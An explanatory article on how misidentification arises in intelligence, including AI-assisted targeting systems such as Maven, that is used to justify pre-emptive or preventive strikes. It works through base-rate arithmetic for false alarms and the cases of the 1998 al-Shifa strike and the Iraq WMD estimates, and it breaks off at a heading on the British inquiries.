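# Misidentification in AI-assisted intelligence used to justify pre-emptive action

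## What can be misidentified, and why rare threats produce false alarms

Governments sometimes use force or sabotage to stop a harm that has not happened yet. To do so they depend on intelligence, which is the information that agencies collect about other states and armed groups and the conclusions that analysts draw from it. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does part of this work, such as picking out vehicles and buildings in satellite images, searching intercepted communications for patterns, ranking possible targets and drafting summaries for officers. Misidentification is a wrong judgement about what a target is, who is responsible for an act, or what an activity is for. It happened long before AI, and it can lead to a missile strike on a building that posed no threat.

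### Pre-emptive and preventive action

Pre-emptive action is force, sabotage or another coercive measure that a government takes to stop a harm it believes is about to happen. Preventive action is the same kind of measure taken against a danger that may arise later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, treats Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War, as the archetype of pre-emption. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, was preventive because no Iraqi nuclear attack was imminent, though Israel was about to lose its chance to forestall one. RAND also counts the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive. None of these three decisions involved AI.

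Before a pre-emptive strike, intelligence has to establish whether an attack is coming and how soon, while before a preventive one it has to establish what the opponent will be able and willing to do in future, which RAND treats as mainly a problem of prediction. Governments also have a motive to describe preventive attacks as pre-emptive, since a truly pre-emptive attack counts as self-defence under international law and a preventive one usually does not. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used the word "preemption" for both.

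Armed forces also try to pre-empt an enemy's next move during a war. RAND treats this as a separate category, "operational preemption". Much of the public evidence on AI in targeting comes from wars already under way, so it is more useful for understanding how machine-assisted judgements about targets go wrong than how governments decide to start a conflict.

### Three questions about a suspicious site

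Identification means deciding what an object, place or person is, such as whether a building is a barracks or a school. Attribution means deciding who carried out or ordered an act, such as a cyberattack. Assessing purpose or intent means deciding what an activity is for and what the people behind it mean to do. An intelligence assessment can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

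An imaginary factory makes pesticides. Satellite images show reaction vessels, storage tanks and a guarded fence, and trade records show deliveries of industrial chemicals. An analyst correctly concludes that the building is a chemical plant, that a state-owned company runs it, and that its equipment could produce something poisonous. The analyst then wrongly concludes that the plant makes chemical weapons for the army. In fact, the guards are there because of thieves, and the product goes to farms. The plant is "dual-use", meaning that the same equipment can serve civilian and military ends. Order books, samples, or testimony from someone who works there would have helped correct the mistake. A sharper photograph would not, because the analyst had already identified the building and its equipment correctly.

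RAND makes the same point about intentions in general, which analysts can deduce only to a limited degree from easily visible objects and actions. Even when an enemy's preparations are conspicuous, analysts are likely to need closely held information from human sources or intercepted signals to tell an attack from a feint or a defensive measure. AI image recognition is good at identifying what is easily visible, but a more confident identification of a chemical plant gives no information about what the plant is for.

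### From raw data to a decision

Errors can enter at any of the several steps between a satellite pass and a strike. *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the group of the most senior US military officers, describes the US version of this process.

Satellites, drones, radar, intercepted calls and informants supply the raw material, which an analyst or a model then classifies. The US military's main software for this is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a platform that takes in data from more than 150 sources. Its image-recognition models, trained on millions of labelled pictures, draw yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. The models also give each detection a confidence score, according to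 Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

Analysing communications requires different models, which make different mistakes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes software that transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted speech, and points out that a poorly trained version may flag a harmless local expression as suspect. Other systems look for patterns in who calls whom; Israel's Lavender turns such patterns into a risk score for each person.

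In the US procedure, a command or agency then nominates the labelled object as a possible target, and staff record it in a central military database with its location, its function and the sources for both. People who handle the target later may work from this record without ever opening the original image, and an outdated entry can look to them much like a sound one.

A proposed target goes through two reviews, vetting and validation. Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) normally take part. Each votes on whether the object performs the recorded function for the named adversary, so a single vote covers identification, attribution and purpose. Operations staff and lawyers then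 validate the target by checking whether it fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validation isn't meant to repeat the factual check, so a building with the wrong description can pass without anyone making a legal error. The validated target goes on a list, and the commander approves a ranked selection from it for attack.

AI can also support these later steps as part of a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, sorts or ranks intelligence and recommends options to the people who decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that commanders can use Maven and its language model to generate target lists by type, rank them by strategic importance and get new lists within minutes of a damage report. Language models also put intelligence reports into plain language and, according to Al-Monitor (2026),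 have opened Maven to a far wider range of users. But a summary that leaves out an analyst's "possibly" makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

A human officer still reviews the recommendations and authorises the strike or passes the case upward. How much protection this gives depends partly on the time available and partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against other evidence or without looking for any. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) examines this bias through a target-identification task. On time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 instruction assumes vetting sessions of about 20 targets, with ten working days for an answer and 48 hours in urgent cases. The head of the geospatial agency has put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, Tom's Hardware reports. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits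 the system with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Many recommendations may concern targets that staff vetted long ago, so these figures are not directly comparable. But if even a small share of the recommendations concern new targets, the agencies could not vet them at the pace the instruction assumes.

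The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, makes vetting optional. Commanders should request it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible dual use, because vetting every target would overload the agencies and take attention away from the risky cases. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce analysts, but it relies on commanders to suspect a mistake beforehand, which they won't do if they are confident in the identification.

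### Why most alarms about rare things are false

When a detector looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it seldom errs. The base rate is the share of real threats among everything examined. A false positive is a harmless object, person or activity that the detector flags as dangerous. Wood and colleagues list false positives among the ways AI target recommendations could lead to mistaken and possibly illegal strikes. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

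Suppose a state examines 10,000 sites, of which 10 are real weapons sites, a base rate of one in a thousand. A detector that finds 90% of the real sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 9 weapons sites and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. About 8% of the roughly 109 flags would be correct.

The 1% is the share of harmless sites that the detector wrongly flags, not the share of its flags that are wrong. With 999 harmless sites for every real one, it raises about ten false flags for each real site. On a test set of 5,000 weapons sites and 5,000 harmless ones, the same detector would raise 4,500 correct flags and 50 false ones, so almost 99% of its flags would be right. A good result on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence of how the detector will perform in a search of a whole country in peacetime, and preventive action in particular tends to start from searches for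 rare things.

Suppose a second check of the same quality examines only the 109 flagged sites, and that it is independent, meaning it does not rely on the data or assumptions of the first. It confirms about 8 of the 9 real sites (90%) and wrongly confirms 1 of the 100 harmless ones (1%), so about 89% of the remaining flags are right. A real site is 90 times as likely to trigger a flag as a harmless one (90% against 1%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds that a site is real by 90. Those odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 11 after one flag, and reach about 8 to 1 after the second.

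The second multiplication is legitimate only if the check really is independent. If the second analyst looks at the same image, or trusts the same database entry, every false alarm passes again and the share stays at 8%. In between, the benefit disappears quickly. Suppose that some of the false alarms come from a cause that both checks share, such as an outdated record, and that the second check tests the rest afresh:

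| Second check | Real sites still flagged | Harmless sites still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Fully independent | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Repeats one false alarm in ten | 8 | 11 | 43% |
| Repeats half the false alarms | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Repeats the first check's data | 9 | 100 | 8% |

A small overlap is enough to halve the value of the check, but outsiders cannot see the overlap, only that both analysts have signed.

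US vetting has some protection against mistaking one check for several. Each agency votes within its own intelligence discipline, and must abstain if it lacks expertise or has no intelligence with which to check the target. The staff who requested the votes may not record a missing answer as an abstention. If one agency agrees and three abstain, the result therefore still shows only one agreement. Meanwhile, military data analysis is moving onto fewer systems. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel now use it. A single platform can hold many separate sources, so sharing one does not by itself make two checks dependent, but it makes it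 easier for two people to believe they have checked separately when they have read the same record.

The word "confidence" can hide the risk of misidentification. A model assigns a confidence score to each detection, but unless someone has adjusted that score for the base rate of weapons sites in the search, it does not give the probability that the site is a weapons site. An intelligence agency's confidence level describes how well its sources support a judgement, not how probable the judgement is, so an agency can have high confidence that a threat is unlikely.

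### Why a state may act on weak evidence anyway

If the state in the example attacked every flagged site, it would destroy 9 weapons sites and about 100 harmless ones. If it waited for an independent second flag, it would destroy 8 weapons sites and 1 harmless one. The second check would spare about 99 harmless sites, but it would take time and miss roughly one more weapons site. The choice is easy for most threats but harder if the missed site might hold a nuclear weapon.

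RAND reduces the decision to how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack and how much better off the state would be if it struck first. When the threat is doubtful and the advantage small, leaders readily turn to deterrence instead. The decision is difficult when the threat is doubtful but the advantage is very large, because the consequences of doing nothing may be extreme, while those of striking needlessly are also considerable. There is a separate dispute, about standards of proof, over how probable the threat must be before a strike is justified.

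Delay can also lose the chance to strike. After the Osirak raid, Iraq made its weapons programmes less vulnerable to attack, very successfully in RAND's judgement, and other states with something to hide can be expected to do the same. A government that spends a year confirming a target may find that the target has moved underground. Some uncertainty will remain however long it waits, because more collection can reveal what a plant produces but not what another government will do in five years if that government has not yet decided.

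But a needless strike also does harm, beginning with the people it kills. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the 2016 instruction's warning that careless target development can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies. Even a correct warning does not always justify striking first. In October 1973, Israel's leaders decided against a pre-emptive attack on Egypt because the political harm outweighed a considerable military advantage.

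## The 1998 strike on a medicine factory in Sudan

In August 1998 the United States, unlike Israel in 1973, chose to strike first. It acted on a warning that was probably wrong and destroyed a factory that made much of Sudan's medicine. President Bill Clinton's advisers believed that the factory, al-Shifa in Khartoum, was making an ingredient of the nerve agent VX for al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's network. AI played no part in the intelligence or the strike. Much of the evidence later became public, so it is possible to see whether each piece concerned what the place was, who was behind it, or what it was for.

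### From the embassy bombings to the strike

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Nairobi, Kenya, and Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, killing 224 people and injuring about 5,000. US intelligence quickly and correctly identified al-Qaeda as responsible. *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, credits a year of monitoring al-Qaeda's cell in Nairobi. The day after the bombings George Tenet, the director of the CIA, brought Clinton's senior advisers a report that terrorist leaders would soon gather at a camp in Afghanistan. The advisers quickly agreed to attack the gathering.

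They argued for longer about Sudan, where bin Laden had lived until 1996. One possible target was a tannery he supposedly owned. Clinton took it off the list because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Laden much harm. Al-Shifa stayed on the list because destroying it might keep nerve gas out of al-Qaeda's hands.

The case against al-Shifa predated the bombings. On 5 August the staff of Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX" from a plant in Sudan. Senior State Department officials believed they had received a similar assessment independently, but the 9/11 Commission concluded that both groups were probably relying on the same report, in which case their agreement was not independent confirmation. James Risen later reported in the New York Times that analysts in the State Department's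 own intelligence bureau thought the evidence was weak.

Mary McCarthy, who was responsible for intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, at first told the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, that the government would need "much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any options. Attorney General Janet Reno also had qualms, and later recalled that the "premise kept shifting". Berger told the Commission he had worried that if the government spared the plant, someone might release nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later.

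On 20 August US Navy ships fired cruise missiles at the Afghan camps and at al-Shifa. In Afghanistan the missiles killed 20 to 30 people, by Tenet's count, and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. In Khartoum they destroyed the factory, killed a night watchman and wounded about ten other people.

Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who were on the National Security Council staff when the strike took place, defended it in The New York Review of Books in 2001 as an attempt to pre-empt further attacks. The CIA had credible information that other al-Qaeda plots were nearly ready, but none of it concerned the factory. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center whom they quote, wrote that the intelligence did not point to any specific plan by bin Laden to use chemicals. The attack on al-Shifa therefore fits the definition of preventive action better than that of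 pre-emptive action.

### The soil sample

The only physical evidence that officials made public was a soil sample that a CIA operative had collected secretly. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA (O-ethyl methylphosphonothioic acid), a chemical that forms near the end of one process for making VX. This was only partial evidence of the factory's purpose. According to Pillar, the operative took the soil from outside the plant. The result meant that EMPTA had been on the ground at that spot, but it could not show whether the factory had made the chemical, stored it or had nothing to do with it.

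Officials claimed more than this. Just after the strike, a senior intelligence official told reporters, "We know with high confidence that Shifa produces a precursor". On 8 September Kenneth Bacon, the Pentagon's spokesman, repeated that the plant "does make Empta". The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998) includes a correction at that point, saying that the plant "had evidence of Empta present". The sample could support at most the corrected wording.

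Critics objected that only one laboratory had analysed the soil and that nobody could vouch for how it was handled while the operative had it. Benjamin and Simon reasonably answer that spies cannot meet a court's standards for handling evidence. But a second laboratory could have caught an error by the first, and testing a new sample could have revealed contamination or tampering. In July, a month before the strike, the CIA had reportedly recommended collecting more soil.

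There was also disagreement about whether the result had an innocent explanation. The CIA told reporters that EMPTA had no commercial use anywhere. The international body that monitors the ban on chemical weapons said it could have legitimate uses in making fungicides and antibiotics, though nobody seems to have documented an actual product. Others suggested the laboratory had confused EMPTA with fonofos, a farm insecticide with a similar structure. Eric Croddy, who has written on the case, argues that the two molecules are too different to be easily confused. Pillar thought no innocent explanation was plausible at this location.

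Pillar also disclosed that samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan had contained no EMPTA. This makes it less likely that some common farm chemical was triggering the test. But the more sites the CIA sampled, the greater the chance that at least one would give a false positive. It is impossible to say how much greater without knowing the number of sites.

The chemistry raises a further doubt. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) describes an experiment at one of the laboratories that later tested the ruins for the factory's owner. Chemists there added EMPTA to Sudanese soil. A considerable amount had broken down after one day, and after five days they could recover less than 2%. The CIA's sample reportedly wasn't analyzed for a month. If the chemical decayed at anything like that rate in storage, almost none should have remained. Perhaps the soil had held a great deal of it, the storage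 conditions slowed the decay, or the laboratory that analyzed the sample made a mistake.

EMPTA breaks down into a related chemical, EMPA, which probably lasts for years. British scientists found a residue of the nerve agent sarin, very similar to EMPA, in a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after a chemical attack. Finding EMPA in the CIA's soil sample would have strengthened the case considerably, but US officials published no details of the analysis.

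After the strike, the factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned his own tests, supervised by Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University. According to the socialist news site WSWS (1999), the samples came from 13 locations, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole plant. Several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA. The absence of EMPA is stronger evidence than the absence of EMPTA, which would have decayed by then.

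In a 2002 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin objected that an interested party had paid for this work, that Tullius never went to Sudan or published his findings, and that firefighters' water and seasonal rain had washed the site. These are good reasons to discount the clean surface soil, but weaker reasons to discount the clean septic tank. The tests count against regular production of EMPTA inside the factory, but they cannot rule out that sealed containers passed through it, and they do not directly contradict a positive sample from outside the fence.

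Michael Barletta of the Monterey Institute reviewed the public evidence in a study that Sudan circulated with the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998). He thought it possible that al-Shifa had made or stored EMPTA but more probable that it had played no part in chemical weapons, and the soil evidence does not support a much firmer conclusion either way.

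### The link to bin Laden

The evidence linking al-Shifa to bin Laden was financial and indirect. The official who briefed reporters said that bin Laden had contributed money to Sudan's state-run Military Industrial Corporation, and that "we believe" al-Shifa was part of it. Even if both claims were true, contributing to a large corporation would not necessarily have given bin Laden control of one of its factories or a claim on what it made. McCarthy had called the link between bin Laden and the plant "rather uncertain at this point". By 8 September Bacon was claiming only "some financial arrangement" between bin Laden and elements in Sudan, "possibly those related to this plant".

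Idris had bought the factory in March 1998, and the CIA reportedly did not know this when it proposed the target. The agency later said it had found financial ties between him and Egyptian Islamic Jihad, a group close to al-Qaeda. Kroll, an investigations firm that Idris hired, found no connection to terrorism. Any claim that he was a front for someone else would have needed separate evidence, which the CIA could hardly have gathered before the strike without knowing he owned the factory.

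The United States had limited sources in Sudan. Whitfield (1998), in *Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings*, a speech to the House of Representatives by a Republican critic of Clinton, relays a New York Times reconstruction of the decision to strike. The United States had pulled its spies out of the country more than two years earlier, and in January 1996 the CIA had withdrawn over 100 reports from an outside source on threats to Americans there, which it judged to be fabrications. This history was a good reason to look for a second source in 1998, though it does not show that the reporting that year was also false.

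The best support for the general suspicion came from Jamal al-Fadl, a defector from al-Qaeda who testified in 2001 at the trial over the embassy bombings. He said that around 1993 or 1994 he had visited a building in Hilat Koko, a district of Khartoum, where people told him that al-Qaeda was helping Sudan's government make chemical weapons. Hilat Koko is a few miles from al-Shifa, which did not open until 1997. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported days after the strike that UN inspectors who suspected that Iraq had moved weapons work to Sudan were also interested in a different site, smaller and more heavily guarded.

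Benjamin and Simon accept that this means the target may have been wrong, but think it most plausible that both plants were involved and that EMPTA moved between them. They include al-Shifa only because of the soil sample, so al-Fadl's testimony does not independently support the choice of target. If he was right and the soil result was wrong, the missiles destroyed a medicine factory and missed the actual weapons work.

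### What officials did not know about the factory

The officials who chose al-Shifa as a target did not know that it made medicines, though many people in Khartoum did. Barletta, drawing on press reports, describes it as the largest of the city's six pharmaceutical plants, with over 300 workers. It made drugs for malaria, diabetes and tuberculosis as well as veterinary medicines, and reportedly supplied 50 to 60% of Sudan's pharmaceutical needs. Defense Secretary William Cohen told the New York Times that the United States did not learn that the plant made medicines until three days after the attack. Asked about this at the Department of Defense briefing, Bacon said he understood the quotation to be accurate.

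Benjamin and Simon give a different account, in which the CIA knew the plant made medicines, but cabinet officials and Berger, who had been calling al-Shifa simply a chemical plant, were never told. Berger had kept the planning to a very small group for secrecy, which may have left out people who could have corrected him.

Bacon argued that the medicines changed nothing, because the United States had learned in Iraq that chemical weapons plants usually have, or appear to have, a civilian use. That is fair, but ordinary production is not evidence of weapons production, so the case still rested entirely on the soil sample and the financial links. The medicines still mattered to the decision, because Clinton had spared the tannery to avoid harming uninvolved people, and nobody could properly apply the same reasoning to al-Shifa without knowing how many patients depended on it.

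### Deaths from lost medicines

Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador to Sudan from 1996 to 2000, wrote in 2001 that "several tens of thousands of deaths" was a "reasonable guess" at the toll from the resulting shortage of medicines. Later writers often repeat the figure, which Daum offered only as a guess. The factory's share of the market makes serious harm plausible, but the death toll would also depend on how quickly imports replaced the lost drugs and how many patients went without treatment in the meantime.

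The strike also disrupted famine relief. Human Rights Watch wrote to Clinton that many relief efforts had stopped indefinitely, including an American-run one in an area where more than fifty people were dying each day. Famine was already killing people there, so the strike cannot have caused all of those deaths. Eric Reeves, a critic of the strike, argued in The New York Review of Books that Washington had recklessly exposed the aid operation to retaliation by Sudan. Benjamin replied that Sudan never blocked any aid. Both accounts can be true, because the agencies had withdrawn American staff themselves, fearing reprisals. Benjamin and Simon concede that the United States should have offered to make up the shortfall in medicines but did not.

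### Credibility and the next decisions

After the strike, the US Treasury froze Idris's assets, and when he sued, it released them within months. Much of the press took this as an admission that the missiles had hit the wrong target. Officials said they could not defend the freeze in court without exposing secret intelligence about bin Laden's finances. The release does not show whether the target was wrong, since a government might have released the assets whether its secret evidence was strong or weak.

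An outside inspection might have settled more, because inspectors who arrived in the first weeks could have taken their own samples before the rains did most of their damage. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to authorise one, which the United States opposed. The Council did not take the matter up, according to Human Rights Watch, and Sudan later seemed to drop the request as it sought better relations.

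Idris and his company also filed two suits over the factory itself. The first sought the value of their property. In its Supreme Court brief, *El-Shifa Pharm. v. United States*, the Department of Justice treats the plant as enemy property because the President had determined that it was. The second suit sought $50 million, according to JURIST's *DC Circuit dismisses suit against US for 1998 executive order to bomb* (2009), and included a claim that officials had defamed the owners by tying them to bin Laden. Both suits failed. In the final appeal of the second, Griffith (2010), writing for the court, applied the political question doctrine, under which judges leave certain decisions to the President and Congress, so no court ruled on whether the intelligence was right.

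In April 2000, after reading that the CIA had disciplined staff over the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Clinton asked whether the agency had also picked the wrong target in Sudan. Clarke and McCarthy (2000) replied in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*. According to Benjamin, the review behind their reply found the CIA's assessment valid. McCarthy's signature makes that finding somewhat more credible because she had been an early sceptic, but the review was not an independent check. Clinton, Vice President Al Gore, Berger, Tenet and Clarke all told the 9/11 Commission that they had been right about the plant, citing the soil evidence. The Commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support them.

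The Commission also judged that using force against bin Laden probably became harder afterwards because of the "cumulative effect" of the failure to kill him, the fierce partisanship of the time, the weakness of the al-Shifa evidence, and the accusation that Clinton had ordered the strikes to distract the public from the Monica Lewinsky scandal. Berger, however, said he felt no constraint.

The administration had other reasons for caution. Clarke wanted repeated strikes on the Afghan camps, but Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the camps too primitive to be worth expensive missiles, and Clinton and Berger worried that more misses would win bin Laden recruits. It is impossible to say how much of the later caution was due to al-Shifa. But a week after the strikes, Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, warned Cohen that the experience had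 confirmed the need for "a clearly articulated rationale" before the United States attacked again.

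## Iraq's missing weapons and the decisions that followed

Four years after Slocombe's warning, the United States did give a detailed public rationale for a much larger attack, and most of the intelligence in it was wrong. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for the government, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had revived its nuclear programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented much of the same material to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, and a US-led coalition invaded in March. By the time British combat forces left in 2009, the war had killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). AI played no part in the Iraq assessments, and no known part in the later decisions described here.

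Washington and London argued mainly that Iraq had breached the disarmament terms of the 1991 ceasefire and that this revived the Security Council's earlier authorisation of force. This legal case did not depend on a right to strike first. To the public, they made a preventive case that Iraq's weapons would become a greater danger if nobody acted. Sir John Chilcot, who chaired Britain's official inquiry into the war, said in 2016 that in March 2003 "there was no imminent threat from Saddam Hussein". The Independent's *Chilcot report* lists this among his most important lines.

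### What the estimate claimed

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of investigators, searched the country for the weapons. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, then compared the group's findings with the estimate. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) gives the results for the three main claims.

| Claim in October 2002 | Stated confidence | Main evidence | What the Survey Group concluded |
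|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme | Moderate | Aluminium tubes | The programme ended in 1991 |
| Iraq had biological weapons, and mobile plants to make them | High | One informant, Curveball | Iraq had destroyed its weapons, and there was no evidence of mobile plants |
| Iraq had chemical weapons and was making more | High | Tanker trucks in satellite images | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of production since |

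The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed. They also had good reasons to be suspicious, because Iraq had used chemical weapons, obstructed UN inspectors and, before the 1991 Gulf War, hidden a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service had guessed. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to give up the weapons. The Commission blamed analysts for letting their hypothesis that Iraq still had the weapons harden until they were, in effect, asking for proof that it had none. It did not blame them for starting from that hypothesis.

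### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. This would have explained why inspectors had never found any. The Germans passed his information to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that handles human sources, but refused to let Americans question him.

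Between January 2000 and September 2001 the service distributed almost 100 of his reports without trying to find out whether he was honest. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and considered a source validated once analysts found his information credible. But analysts could only judge whether his account was consistent, technically plausible and in keeping with the access he claimed, and a liar with an engineering background could meet all three criteria.

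The estimate attributed its information on the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Three other people had mentioned such plants, in one report each. One was an asylum seeker who contradicted his own account after the war. Another came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but failed to recall his report, so analysts were using it again by July, and it reached both the estimate and Powell's speech. Readers of the estimate could not tell that nearly all the reporting came from one man. Analysts had a similar problem because CIA reports usually did not show whether a series came from several informants or from one informant repeating himself.

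Other evidence seemed to confirm Curveball's claim but supported only weaker ones. Satellite images showed that buildings he described were where he said they were, which meant at most that he had been there. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that mentioned "mobile fermentation". US contractors reproduced his design and reported that it worked. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* includes unanswered questions from the bioweapons expert Milton Leitenberg about exactly what they had built. Even a perfect replica would have shown only that Iraq could have made such a plant.

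The best independent check contradicted his account. In 2001 two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive foreign intelligence. When images of another reported site showed no mobile plant, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it. Because analysts could always explain missing evidence this way, no failed search could count against his account.

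CIA officers who dealt with the German service were more doubtful. In the autumn of 2002 a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but that his service would deny this if asked. At a heated meeting in December, a colleague of the division chief argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that the CIA shouldn't rely on him. The CIA's biological weapons analyst answered that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. The official who had called the meeting deferred to her as the "master" of the case.

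Powell spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material from his speech, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone there told him of the doubts about Curveball. The division chief said he had warned both George Tenet, still the CIA's director, and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, but neither remembered it. *The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005) reports that Curveball's German handlers say they had told US officials his information was "not proven", and were shocked when Powell used it.

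The evidence seemed to improve for a while after the invasion, when coalition forces found two trailers that the CIA called probable biological weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of them and picked out components that he said resembled those he had described, so the man who made the claim was also helping to confirm it. But the Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen. Investigators also learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said his office started the secret programme, and that he was abroad in 1998 when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reporting two months later.

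### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at great speed to enrich it for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely bodies for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi artillery rocket.

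The rocket explanation was easy to check. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those Iraq had used for the Nasser 81 in 1996, and were made of the same alloy, which Iraq had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later admitted they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. The Center's opinion made the CIA more confident in its own. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied to make the Nasser, the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

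The tubes' performance in a centrifuge was harder to determine. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made with them could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make enough for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many. An order of that size makes more sense for rockets, because an army uses them up.

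All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this agreement when it told policymakers about the dispute. Many analysts then treated this possible use as evidence that Iraq intended it, the same mistake as in the imaginary case of the pesticide factory. They interpreted other facts in the same way. The estimate described the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer had quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a less exacting version. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

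Iraq's demand for very precisely made tubes did count against the rocket explanation, since its rocket programme had used, and was still accepting, cruder ones. The Survey Group attributed the demand largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers who feared their superiors and tightened the specifications to look effective. The Department of Energy told the Senate's intelligence committee that inexperienced engineers often ask for more precision than they need when copying a design.

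### Agreement without independence

The National Security Agency and the imagery agency both sided with the CIA on the tubes. But the Commission found that intercepted communications had generally been useless on the nuclear question, and that satellite images had revealed little about the purpose of any activity. Later US rules for vetting targets require an agency to abstain if it has no intelligence of its own on the target.

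The Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, but for different reasons. It rejected the tube evidence that had persuaded the other agencies and relied partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, to which they gave little weight. The Niger documents turned out to be forgeries. The department's analyst at the drafting meetings, who denied any political pressure, later conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq had no revived programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the overall nuclear judgement.

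Outsiders saw only part of this disagreement. The research institute ISIS, which published dissenting views on the tubes, recalls that senior officials spoke in September 2002 as if no expert disagreed (ISIS 2003). Powell acknowledged the dispute in his speech but said that most US experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* finds that the Energy Department analysts, whose technical work was right, had been "effectively shut out of the process".

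The case for chemical weapons had a similar weakness. Satellite images showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at ammunition depots, and Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons again, though they could have been carrying water or firefighting equipment. From this they inferred that the army already had chemical weapons in its supply system, and then that Iraq must have restarted production. Each inference depended on the one before, but the estimate did not reflect the accumulated uncertainty. Sightings of the trucks had also risen in spring 2002, at least partly because the United States had begun taking more pictures.

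The estimate's two high-confidence claims, about biological and chemical weapons, both rested partly on Curveball's reports. One senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little chemical capability. The biological reports then "pushed" them back, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

### The British inquiries

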